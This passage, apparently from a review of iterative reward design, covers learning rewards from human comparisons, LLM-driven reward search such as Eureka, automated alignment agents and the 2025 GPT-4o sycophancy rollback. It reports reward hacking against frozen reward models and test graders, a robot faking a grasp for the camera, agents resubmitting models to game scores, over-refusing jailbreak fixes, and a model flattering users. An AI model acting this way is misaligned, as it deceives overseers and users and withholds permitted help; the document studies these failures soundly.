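### Searching for the next failure

Designers still have to choose the environments. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, gave that choice to a program. After each revision, the program updates its probabilities for the true reward, then proposes the environment $M$ that it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most:

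$$f(M) = H(w \mid \text{rewards so far}) - \mathbb{E}\left[H(w \mid \text{rewards so far, and the next one for } M)\right]$$

$H$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when only one reward is possible. In Alice's example, the program considers it equally likely that lava is harmless and that it is bad. Another map of grass and dirt wouldn't help decide between them, but a map with lava would, so the program would show Alice such a map during development. This works only if the pool of candidate maps includes one with lava.

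He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and traffic cones. With simulated designers, the method did better than both random choice and a rule that picked the most crowded roads. Crowded roads were often uninformative because earlier revisions of the reward had already dealt with them. One useful environment was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward led to a crash.

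Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution then revised rewards over four rounds with each method of choosing environments. He and Dragan counted seven kinds of violation, such as collisions and leaving the road, and their method led to the fewest on average. Some of the failures the experts rated worst were not among the seven kinds. In several, the car narrowly missed another vehicle, which a test for collisions would not have caught.

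Fewer violations after the same number of rounds suggests that designers would need fewer rounds, but the study did not measure hours saved. The search also takes a lot of computing, because the program has to plan a route for every combination of sampled reward and candidate environment. With 100 of each, a single proposal would require 10,000 plans. That is practical with the fast planner in this study, but if each plan required training a policy at the earlier hypothetical price of $5, one proposal would cost $50,000. He and Dragan acknowledge they don't yet know how to combine the method efficiently with reinforcement learning.

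### Learning a reward from comparisons

People can recognise a good backflip without being able to write a formula for one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore had people compare pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and trained a neural network, called a reward model, to predict their choices. While the agent trained on the reward predicted by this model, people kept comparing clips of the agent's recent behaviour, and the model kept learning from their answers.

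The reward model assigns a reward $\hat{r}$ to each step, which depends on the observation $o$ and the action $a$. The probability that a person prefers clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$ depends on the totals:

$$\hat{P}(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^2, a_t^2)}$$

If the totals are 2 and 1, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is 73 per cent. Training adjusts the network to minimise the following loss over all the comparisons:

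$$\text{loss} = -\sum \log \hat{P}(\text{the person's choice})$$

For a tie, the program averages the logarithms for the two possible choices. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chooses the first clip and 1.31 if the person chooses the second, so a wrong prediction changes the network more. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10 per cent chance of a random answer, because people make mistakes even on easy pairs.

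Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average. With 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robot tasks. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons.

| Task | Comparisons | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot tasks | 700 | 35 to 58 minutes (calculated) |
| Backflip by a simulated robot | 900 | Under an hour (reported) |
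| Running on one leg | 800 | Under an hour (reported) |
| Keeping level with other cars in Enduro, a racing game | 1,300 | 65 to 108 minutes (calculated) |
| Atari games | 5,500 | Up to about 5 hours (reported) |

(The calculated times assume three to five seconds per comparison.)

The backflip allows a rare comparison with reward engineering. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team also spent two hours writing a reward by hand for the same robot. The result was

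$$r = b\,(1 + 0.3h + 0.1v + 0.05s)$$

where $b$ measures backward rotation, $h$ height, $v$ the effort of the joints and $s$ backward sliding. The robot did flip, but the team thought it looked much less elegant than the one trained on comparisons.

This is an anecdote about one task. The researchers did both jobs themselves and judged the results, and neither the two hours nor the one hour includes the work of building the software. It is still one of the few cases where anyone recorded how long it took to write a reward by hand.

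Comparisons also shift work away from specialists, because the contractors needed no knowledge of reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari agent needed about $25 of computing and five hours of labelling, costing $36 at the US minimum wage. That $36 would pay for about 22 minutes of a designer's time at the $100 an hour assumed earlier. The computing and labelling estimates are from 2017, and the low labour cost depends on a task that anyone can judge from a short clip.

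### Why the labels have to keep coming

People have to keep comparing clips even after the reward model fits the first batch. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model for Pong sometimes captured only part of what mattered. Agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested the problem more directly on nine games. The full schedule used 6,800 comparisons, 500 before training and the rest spread over 50 million steps. A person taking three to five seconds per comparison would need between 6 and 9 hours. In most runs, a program with access to the game score made the comparisons instead, so the researchers could check the learned reward against the score.

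They then froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Starting with a finished reward model did not significantly improve results in any game, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. These agents found behaviour to which the frozen model gave too much reward, so their predicted reward rose while their game scores collapsed.

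A reward model that is accurate on average can still fail like this because training favours behaviour with a high predicted reward, including behaviour the model overrates. If its errors on 10,000 unfamiliar behaviours are random, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the most overrated behaviour will typically score almost 4 points too high. If people are still comparing clips, they see the exploit once the agent uses it often, and rate it lower. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. When labelling continued, scores sometimes dropped for a while and then recovered.

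A team that changes its algorithm and retrains from scratch can reuse a hand-written reward without further labelling, though the new algorithm may expose old faults in the reward. A learned reward may need new comparisons for the new agent, even when the task is the same.

Demonstrations can reduce the human labour required. Ibarz and colleagues recorded an expert playing each game and trained the agent to imitate the expert before it learned from comparisons. This typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents made no progress from comparisons alone. But demonstrations require somebody who can do the task well. In Enduro, where the expert played poorly, they worsened the agent's performance.

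People can also introduce shaping errors through their labels. The researchers told contractors to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but the contractors tended to prefer clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The reward model learned to reward this exploration, and agents got stuck repeating useless movements. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors penalised the agent for dying, which the game score does not do. Human labels produced clearly worse results than the program's labels in three of the nine games.

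A person can only judge what the clip shows. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. The team added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, which was another round of correction even though nobody had written a reward by hand.

### Repairing a reward with comparisons

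Learning everything from comparisons wastes whatever the designer already knows. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a method that keeps the hand-written reward and learns only a correction $g$:

$$\hat{r}(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

In each round, the program trains a policy on the current reward. A person then compares a trajectory from that policy with one from a reference policy, such as an older controller, and chooses the better one. The program fits the reward correction to all the choices so far and uses the corrected reward in the next round. The reference policy doesn't have to be good, because it is there to provide a contrast with whatever flaw in the reward the trained policy is exploiting.

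The answers alone don't determine how to correct the reward. In the invented boat-race figures, circling earns 400 points and finishing earns 200, but a person prefers finishing. The program could match that preference by raising the reward for finishing or lowering the reward for circling. In the first section, a 300-point bonus for finishing made the boat's best plan to circle six times and then finish. If the program lowers the reward for each lagoon target from 10 to −1, going straight to the finish earns 200, circling six times and then finishing earns 182, and circling forever earns 4.

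The method favours the second kind of repair by adding two penalties to the usual loss:

$$L(g) = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1\, \underset{\text{agree}}{\text{mean}} \left[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\right] + \lambda_2\, \underset{\text{disagree}}{\text{mean}} \left[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\right]$$

The first penalty discourages changing the rewards of trajectories that the written reward already ranks as the person does. The second applies where the two rankings disagree. It discourages changing the reward of the trajectory the person prefers, which favors lowering the reward of the other one instead. Both penalties fade over time, in case the written reward was too low somewhere and needs to be raised.

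Three of the four test environments (traffic, COVID and insulin) come from the study by Pan and colleagues. The insulin task is reversed, so the proxy favours cheap treatment and the true reward favours the patient's health. In the fourth, an agent is supposed to water tomatoes but can step on a square that makes them all look watered.

After two rounds, the repaired rewards produced better policies than every alternative in three environments and matched the best alternative in traffic. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and an earlier correction method by Cao and colleagues (2025), which uses the ordinary loss and selects the most uncertain pairs for comparison. Each result is an average of only three runs, but the advantage was statistically significant at some stage of training in every environment except traffic.

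The repaired rewards also worked when used to train new policies from different random seeds. Longer training did no harm in the traffic and COVID tasks, but in the insulin task it eventually made the true result worse, so a repaired reward can still fail under further optimisation.

A program with access to the true reward supplied all the answers. The researchers chose this partly because expert labels would have cost too much. Each comparison covers two complete trajectories, which run to 5,760 steps in the insulin task, so nobody could answer in three to five seconds. The study shows that repair needs fewer comparisons than learning from scratch, but it doesn't measure how many hours of expert time that would save.

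Robotics researchers have looked for preferences in work that people already do. A person supervising a real robot often has to take over when it is about to make a mistake, and *OHP-RL* (2026) treats each takeover as a sign that the person prefers some other behaviour. The method reduced the intervention needed in tests on three tasks with a Franka robot arm. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compares the person's action with the one the policy would have taken, and uses the difference to lower the estimated value of the steps that led to the takeover. It reports a 24.5 per cent higher average success rate across five real-robot tasks, and training that converged 1.3 times as fast. Neither method needs a separate session to label these preferences, but a person still has to watch the robot.

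*SPEAR* (2026) replaces the human judge with a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. Each comparison then requires computation instead of human labour, and some pairs are too similar for the model to compare. The method therefore estimates beforehand which pairs the model can tell apart, and runs it only on those that would also improve the reward.

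## Can language models take over the redesign?

SPEAR uses a model only to judge behaviour. A language model can also write the reward function as code, read a summary of how training went and revise the function. These steps cover most of the manual loop of revising, training, inspecting and diagnosing.

### How Eureka revises a reward

Eureka (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) is a program that automates this loop with OpenAI's GPT-4. It first gives the model a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that defines what the agent can observe, such as joint angles and speeds, but withholds any reward that came with the simulator. The model then writes a Python function that returns the total reward and each of its terms.

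The program requests 16 of these functions at once because some of them crash. Even if each had an independent 50% chance of crashing, the chance that all 16 would crash is about 1 in 65,000, and in practice at least one ran in every environment. The program then trains a policy under each working reward, scores the policies on a human-written task metric, and keeps the reward whose policy scored highest.

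During training, the program also records the value of each reward term and of the task metric at regular intervals. It passes these values to the model with advice on how to revise the reward. If success stayed near zero, the model should rewrite the whole reward. If a term hardly changed, the algorithm could not optimise it, so the model should consider rescaling, rewriting or dropping it. The model then writes 16 revisions of the best reward for the next round. Ma and colleagues ran five rounds per search and five searches per task, training up to 400 policies for each task.

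One of their examples is a reward for a simulated hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. The first version added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip, so it paid the hand for keeping its fingers away. A revision replaced this with a term that grows as the fingers approach. Another added a penalty for turning the object at an angular speed $\omega$ above 0.5:

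$$-0.2\, e^{-5(\omega - 0.5)}$$

As printed, the penalty is largest just above the limit, where it is 0.2, and falls to about 0.001 at a speed of 1.5. The term therefore barely penalizes fast spinning, presumably the opposite of what was intended. Eureka selects rewards by task score alone, so it can keep a mistake like this as long as the policy does well.

### The comparison with experts

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, comparing its rewards with those written by the researchers who designed the tasks. They report that Eureka outperformed these experts on 83 per cent of tasks, with an average improvement of 52 per cent. The first figure seems to include ties, because in the detailed results Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine tasks in one collection and 15 of 20 in the other, which is 24 of 29, or 83 per cent. They capped the score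 on each task so that a few very large wins would not dominate the average improvement.

The experts had an advantage because the training settings had been tuned to suit their rewards. Eureka also had an advantage, because its final reward was the best of up to 400 candidates, chosen with the same task metric used in the comparison, while each expert reward was a single fixed entry. GPT-4's first-round rewards were worse than the experts' on average and overtook them only after several rounds. The result is therefore good evidence that searching with many training runs works, but weaker evidence that GPT-4 was better at designing rewards than the experts.

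Feedback appeared to improve the model's rewards. On the nine tasks in the first collection, the average score fell by 28.6 per cent when the model saw only the task metric, without the values of the separate reward terms. The model also did worse when it wrote 32 rewards in one round than when it wrote 16, received the results and wrote 16 more.

Eureka needs a task metric before it can start, such as the distance gained at each step for the running humanoid. Booth and colleagues noted that specifying a metric is often a problem in itself. Eureka does not solve this problem. It searches for a reward that helps the agent score well on the metric, so if the metric is wrong, improving the search will make the agent better at exploiting the error.

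### Putting people back in the loop

Ma and colleagues also tried replacing the automatic summary with comments from a person, who watched the humanoid run and described it in everyday language. The model used these comments to revise the reward one version at a time. Twenty students who had not worked on the project then compared videos of this humanoid and the one trained with the best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the one trained with comments, although it ran more slowly. Its gait was steadier, which a speed-based metric would not measure.

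*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes two other methods that rely on people more systematically. Text2Reward writes a reward from an instruction, and its interactive version revises the reward after a person watches the trained policy and comments on it. REvolve was designed for tasks such as driving, where good behaviour is hard to measure. People compare pairs of videos, the program turns their choices into a rating for each reward, and the highest-rated rewards are more likely to supply material for the next generation. People's written criticisms also go into the prompt. Both methods save the designer from writing code, but somebody has to watch the results of each round.

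### Six methods on the same tasks

Researchers tested these systems with different language models, simulators and amounts of training, so the published results are hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from October 2026, implements 14 methods as settings of one program. It compares six of them on 21 simulated tasks from four collections: ten robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, five simple movement and balancing tasks from MuJoCo, four assistive tasks from Assistax, such as feeding a patient, and two humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench. Claude Opus 5 wrote the rewards for all six methods, which all used the same training algorithm within each collection.

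REvolve did best in every collection except HumanoidBench, where RDA beat it. No other method consistently outperformed the rest. The study ran REvolve in its automated form, with the benchmark's own scores in place of human preferences, so REvolve's success doesn't show that human feedback helps. RDA was the only one of the six methods that didn't receive those scores. It used a vision-language model to evaluate images of the trained policy instead.

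The study also tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks by switching each one on in up to three of the methods. Only four clearly helped:

- evaluating the policy saved at the point in training where it earned the most under the candidate reward
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- ranking rewards by task success
- keeping four turns of earlier exchanges in the prompt

Even if none of the 30 had any effect, about one would have looked helpful by chance at the usual 95 per cent level, so this short list may contain a false positive. Feedback on individual reward terms did not clearly help, though it had seemed important in the original Eureka experiments. The newer language model may need less guidance, or the earlier benefit may have depended on the tasks.

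Another experiment raises doubts about how much revision contributes. Eureka had 80 candidate rewards per search on the ten Meta-World tasks, and the number it wrote in each round varied. A single round of 80, with no feedback, did about as well as five rounds of 16. Feedback helped more when there were only 16 candidates in total. On three of the harder tasks, writing all 16 at once gave the worst results, but on six of the other seven tasks the number per round made no difference. For easy tasks, much of the benefit seems to come from trying many rewards and keeping the best, with little need for diagnosis.

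The researchers also built two methods by adding simple choices to RDA. They tried 24 configurations on four tasks and stopped at the first that clearly beat RDA at the full training budget. This method, ERA-U, judges policies from video. A variant, ERA-S, uses the benchmark's reward to rank candidates. ERA-S ranked first overall and ERA-U second, even without the tasks used in development. But ERA-S had the highest average on only 9 of the 20 tasks that separated the methods.

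### Designer hours exchanged for training runs

In the main comparison, a search normally trained 40 policies, in five rounds of eight candidates. At a million environment steps per policy, each search took 40 million steps. The Assistax tasks needed 20 million steps per policy, or 800 million per search. The last column of the table shows the reported totals divided by the number of searches.

| Tasks | Searches | Reported computing | Average per search |
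|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 800 | About 4,200 hours on eight virtual processors | 5.3 hours |
| MuJoCo | 400 | About 1,400 hours on eight virtual processors | 3.5 hours |
| Assistax | 214 | About 1,600 GPU-hours | 7.5 GPU-hours |
| HumanoidBench | 93 | About 2,200 GPU-hours | 24 GPU-hours |

The GPUs were Nvidia H200s, which are data-centre chips. Across roughly 1,500 searches, the language models processed about 2.2 billion tokens (word fragments), or 1.5 million per search. These totals exclude the development runs.

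The cost model from earlier shows when the exchange is worthwhile. Suppose a designer would need five rounds, each requiring 3 hours of work at $100 an hour and three trained policies, while an automated search would train 40 policies. At $5 per policy, the manual rounds cost $1,575 and the search costs $200. But the search trains 25 more policies, so it costs more than the manual rounds once the price per policy exceeds $60. At $500 per policy, the search costs $20,000 and the manual rounds cost $9,000. These prices are invented, and the calculation leaves out the language model's fees and the time spent writing the task metric and inspecting the final policy.

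A method called CARD reduces the number of training runs by writing one reward per round. Before training, it checks whether the reward ranks stored successful runs above failed ones, and it skips training if the reward fails. CARD used about a tenth of the environment steps of the other methods on the Meta-World and MuJoCo tasks. It performed worse, but by less than the researchers expected given how many fewer steps it used. They infer that adding candidates to each round brings diminishing returns. The check may have contributed little to these results, because in this implementation it worked only on Meta-World and accepted every reward on MuJoCo.

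During the development of ERA-U, a similar check tested whether each reward scored an expert policy higher than a random one. It rejected none of roughly 600 candidates. Evidently, current language models rarely write a reward that fails such an easy test. Faults in their rewards are more likely to involve behaviour that neither policy shows.

### Higher scores and the designer's intent

One way to check whether an automated search also brings the reward closer to what people want is to compare each round's best reward with the reference reward supplied with the environment. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* did this for four methods over five rounds, using the EPIC distance, which ignores scaling and potential-based shaping. On Meta-World, the average distance was about 0.2 for three methods and 0.3 for the fourth, compared with 0.65 for random rewards, so the language model's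 rewards resembled the reference from the start.

Further rounds of revision did not bring the rewards closer to the reference rewards. Among the 40 combinations of a method and a Meta-World task, the distance fell significantly in 1 and rose significantly in 10. Rewards closer to the reference also did not produce noticeably better policies. This is only indirect evidence about intent, because a person wrote the reference reward to make training work, and a reward can move away from it and still encode the task. But the result counts against the idea that repeated revision gradually recovers the designer's own reward.

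Human ratings are more direct evidence. Two of the study's authors watched 257 video clips of trained policies and rated how fully each policy completed the task. For most clips, they also rated how natural the behaviour looked, meaning how closely it matched how they expected somebody to do the task. They did not know which method had produced each clip, but they knew the purpose of the ratings. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

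| Tasks | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The raters mostly agreed with the benchmark on the robot arm, where it is easy to see whether a drawer is open. On Assistax, they were more generous than the benchmark, probably because the camera often didn't show whether a tool was touching the patient. On HumanoidBench, they were much harsher than the benchmark. Nine of the 67 policies scored at least 75 per cent on the reference reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural.

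Both the search methods and the reference reward contributed to this. The researchers wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both received about as much reward as the learned policies. The reference reward was misspecified before any language model was used, and the methods that ranked candidates by it selected for whatever scored well. Two authors are too few to establish what people in general would call natural, but hardly anyone would accept rocking in place as walking.

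Unnatural behaviour can also be dangerous. One Assistax policy controlled a simulated robot that had to scratch a patient's itch. The policy scored well on the reference reward even though the robot at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. But it scored badly on a separate Assistax reward that represents the patient's preferences.

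Using a vision-language model as the judge does not remove the problem. For poor policies, Claude Opus 5's completion ratings were about as close to the benchmark as the human ratings, and for middling policies they were slightly closer. For the best policies, its average error nearly doubled to about 0.42, while the human error stayed near 0.23. The judge's ratings therefore become a less reliable guide for a search as its policies improve. The judge had also scored clips in which the camera hid the outcome. A person noticed this, and the team rendered the clips again.

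### Agents that repair trained language models

Language models can also design repairs for other language models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built agents from Claude Opus 4.8 that look for training methods to reduce one kind of bad behaviour at a time. The paper was originally titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title describes the scope more accurately, because every failure they studied already had benchmarks.

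The ten failures were:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- compliance with jailbreaks, which are disguised harmful requests
- obeying instructions hidden in data
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel on an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, wrote the code and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agents could see one another's results before trying again. They continued until their results stopped improving, for up to 48 hours.

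The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

If a model starts at 0.6 and reaches 0.8, the method has closed half the gap to 1.0. The program combines the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closes 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third scores zero, where an ordinary average would give 53 per cent.

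The leading method for each failure also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. However, scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, so none triggered the safeguard against lost ability.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 per cent, though the paper gives 82 per cent for the agents' best method.

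The researchers and the agents worked under unequal conditions. The researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea for the study's team to implement, and never saw a result or got to revise anything. The agents submitted about 150 scored methods, and the best of 150 noisy scores will tend to be too high. Chen and colleagues decline to treat this as a direct comparison. As with Eureka, the agents' clearest advantage is that they could try many things with little effort.

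An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost $960, and a single human idea could cost $1,200. Training 150 models for half an hour each adds about 75 GPU-hours, and evaluation takes more. Neither total includes the labour of building the system and checking the benchmarks by hand.

The agents' results depended heavily on how the researchers set up the scoring. When agents worked on hidden instructions with only one benchmark, they closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on it. The same method closed only 2.0 per cent of the gap on one related benchmark and made the model worse on another, widening the gap by 11.9 per cent. In a similar test with jailbreaks, some methods scored very well by teaching the model to refuse almost everything, including harmless requests. The researchers had anticipated this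 and rejected such methods automatically. Monitoring also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model hoping for a luckier score. None of the reported methods came from these attempts.

Chen and colleagues did not investigate whether faulty rewards caused the ten failures. They chose models that scored poorly on the relevant benchmarks but well enough to seem capable of the task, and they did not trace the behaviour back to a reward or any other part of the original training. Even the failure called reward hacking was a pattern in how a finished model answered test questions. The agents corrected the models with further training, often on the models' own edited or selected answers, and did not change the original rewards. The study is evidence that automation can reduce the effort of repairing models, but it does not show that an agent can find and fix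 the reward responsible for a failure. The same applies to *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), in which an earlier agent used fine-tuning to reduce sycophancy, political bias and a type of jailbreak.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to correct an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65 per cent on an automated behavioural audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. The best version needed only about 2,400 training examples, but the early version had already received some alignment training. The audit also covered only the failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

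*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research can fail even if the agents do not try to sabotage it. Much of the work is hard to check, so the agents may make systematic errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice. People may then trust an unsafe system. Chen and colleagues avoided the hardest version of this problem by choosing failures that benchmarks can measure. The designer of a new reward often has no such benchmark and would have to write one before handing the redesign to an agent.

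## What does correction involve when language models are the systems being trained?

Developers train language models with two main kinds of reward. One comes from a reward model, which learns from people's comparisons of answers, much as Christiano and colleagues' model learned from comparisons of video clips. It suits qualities such as helpfulness that nobody can write as a formula. The other comes from a grader, such as a set of unit tests (short programs that check whether code behaves correctly), and suits tasks whose results a program can check.

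A team can correct a reward model by collecting new judgements or changing how much its score counts relative to other rewards. Correcting graders requires examining their tests task by task, and a training set may contain thousands of tasks.

### Optimising a reward model too far

Researchers had often seen language models exploit reward models, but human labels cost too much for anyone to measure the effect carefully. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. Gao et al. trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

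They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which captures how far the language model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. Let $d$ be its square root. One method they tested was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a program writes $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The other was reinforcement learning. The gold scores fitted these curves:

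$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and the second at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

Suppose, with invented values, that $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2 for best-of-$n$ sampling. The gold score peaks at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5, which means choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. At $d = 3.5$, the program chooses among about 570,000 answers, which takes about 400 times as much computing, and the gold score falls to 1.05.

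Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, which changed smoothly enough with proxy size to predict the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

More training data also improved the proxy, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, so a team building a new reward model in this set-up would have needed about that many labels before seeing much benefit. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but training on the same comparisons four times brought no improvement.

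A common safeguard is to reduce the reward as the divergence grows. In these experiments, this penalty worked like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

Ordinary noise in the proxy doesn't explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, then each extra point of proxy score brings on average

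$$\frac{\text{Var}(\text{gold})}{\text{Var}(\text{gold}) + \text{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points of gold score. With a noise variance one quarter of the gold variance, that is 0.8 points. The fraction is always positive, so noise of this kind makes the gain disappointing but never turns it into a loss. The proxies must have had errors of some other kind, or noise with a less convenient distribution.

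These results are now mainly of historical interest. The language models belonged to the GPT-3 family, the gold judge stayed fixed, and nobody added labels during training, a step that had prevented lasting exploits in the Atari experiments. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the number of comparisons, the quantity a team would need to budget for labels.

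Over-optimisation also occurs in some newer methods that drop the reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second curve fits these methods too, with GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for the length of answers did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

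### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how a model trained with a faulty combination of rewards reached the public.

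OpenAI trains such updates on several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and included newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

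Changes to a reward can pass separate tests and still fail in combination. Suppose a primary signal has a weight of 0.7 and two new signals have a weight of 0.3 each. A frank answer scores 0.9 on the primary signal and 0.5 on each new one, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 on the primary signal and 0.9 on each new one. The frank answer has the higher weighted total when either new signal is added alone (0.78 to 0.69), but the flattering answer has the higher total when both are added (0.96 to 0.93).

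| Signals in use (all figures invented) | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary only | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Primary and either new signal | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Primary and both new signals | 0.93 | 0.96 |

A team that tested each new signal separately would approve both, and the combined reward would then favour flattery.

The update also did well on OpenAI's standard pre-release evaluations, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

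The user trial was a weak check for this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of feedback that produced the new reward signal. A model that had learned to earn approval by flattery would likely do well on both. The designers in Booth's survey who judged a policy by the reward they were revising had the same problem.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model's behaviour was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

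Restoring an old model is quick, but it doesn't correct the reward, and OpenAI still had to work out which changes had caused the fault. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to refine its training techniques and system prompts. Its longer account described adding sycophancy tests to the release process and letting poor behaviour block a launch even when metrics looked good. This is the best-documented correction of a language model's reward, but the longer account gives only a timeline, not the labour involved or the number of reward versions that followed.

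### Faulty graders during training

If a grader accepts a wrong answer, training reinforces the wrong behaviour. Rejecting right answers discourages the model from giving them, or prevents it from learning anything because every attempt scores zero.

Many training algorithms for language models compare several attempts at one task and reinforce those that score above the group's average. Suppose three of eight attempts solve the task, two exploit a fault in the tests, and three fail. The table shows how far each kind of attempt scores above or below the average under three policies.

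| Treatment of the two exploits | Average reward | Real solution | Exploit | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices, reward 1 | 0.625 | +0.375 | +0.375 | −0.625 |
| Developer detects them, reward 0 | 0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| Developer removes them | 0.5 | +0.5 | No effect | −0.5 |

Developers have used both zero reward and removal from training to handle detected exploits. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a second model that examines solutions that pass the tests and gives zero reward to any exploits it detects. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes excluding confirmed exploits from training instead. Zero reward discourages exploits, but it also penalizes any legitimate solution that the detector flags by mistake. Removing such a solution wastes it but doesn't teach the model to avoid it.

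Neither option repairs the grader, so developers also search for the faults directly. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes an agent that looked for leaked solutions and other weaknesses in the coding environments used for training. The developers fixed what the agent found and reran it until it could no longer exploit any of the environments.

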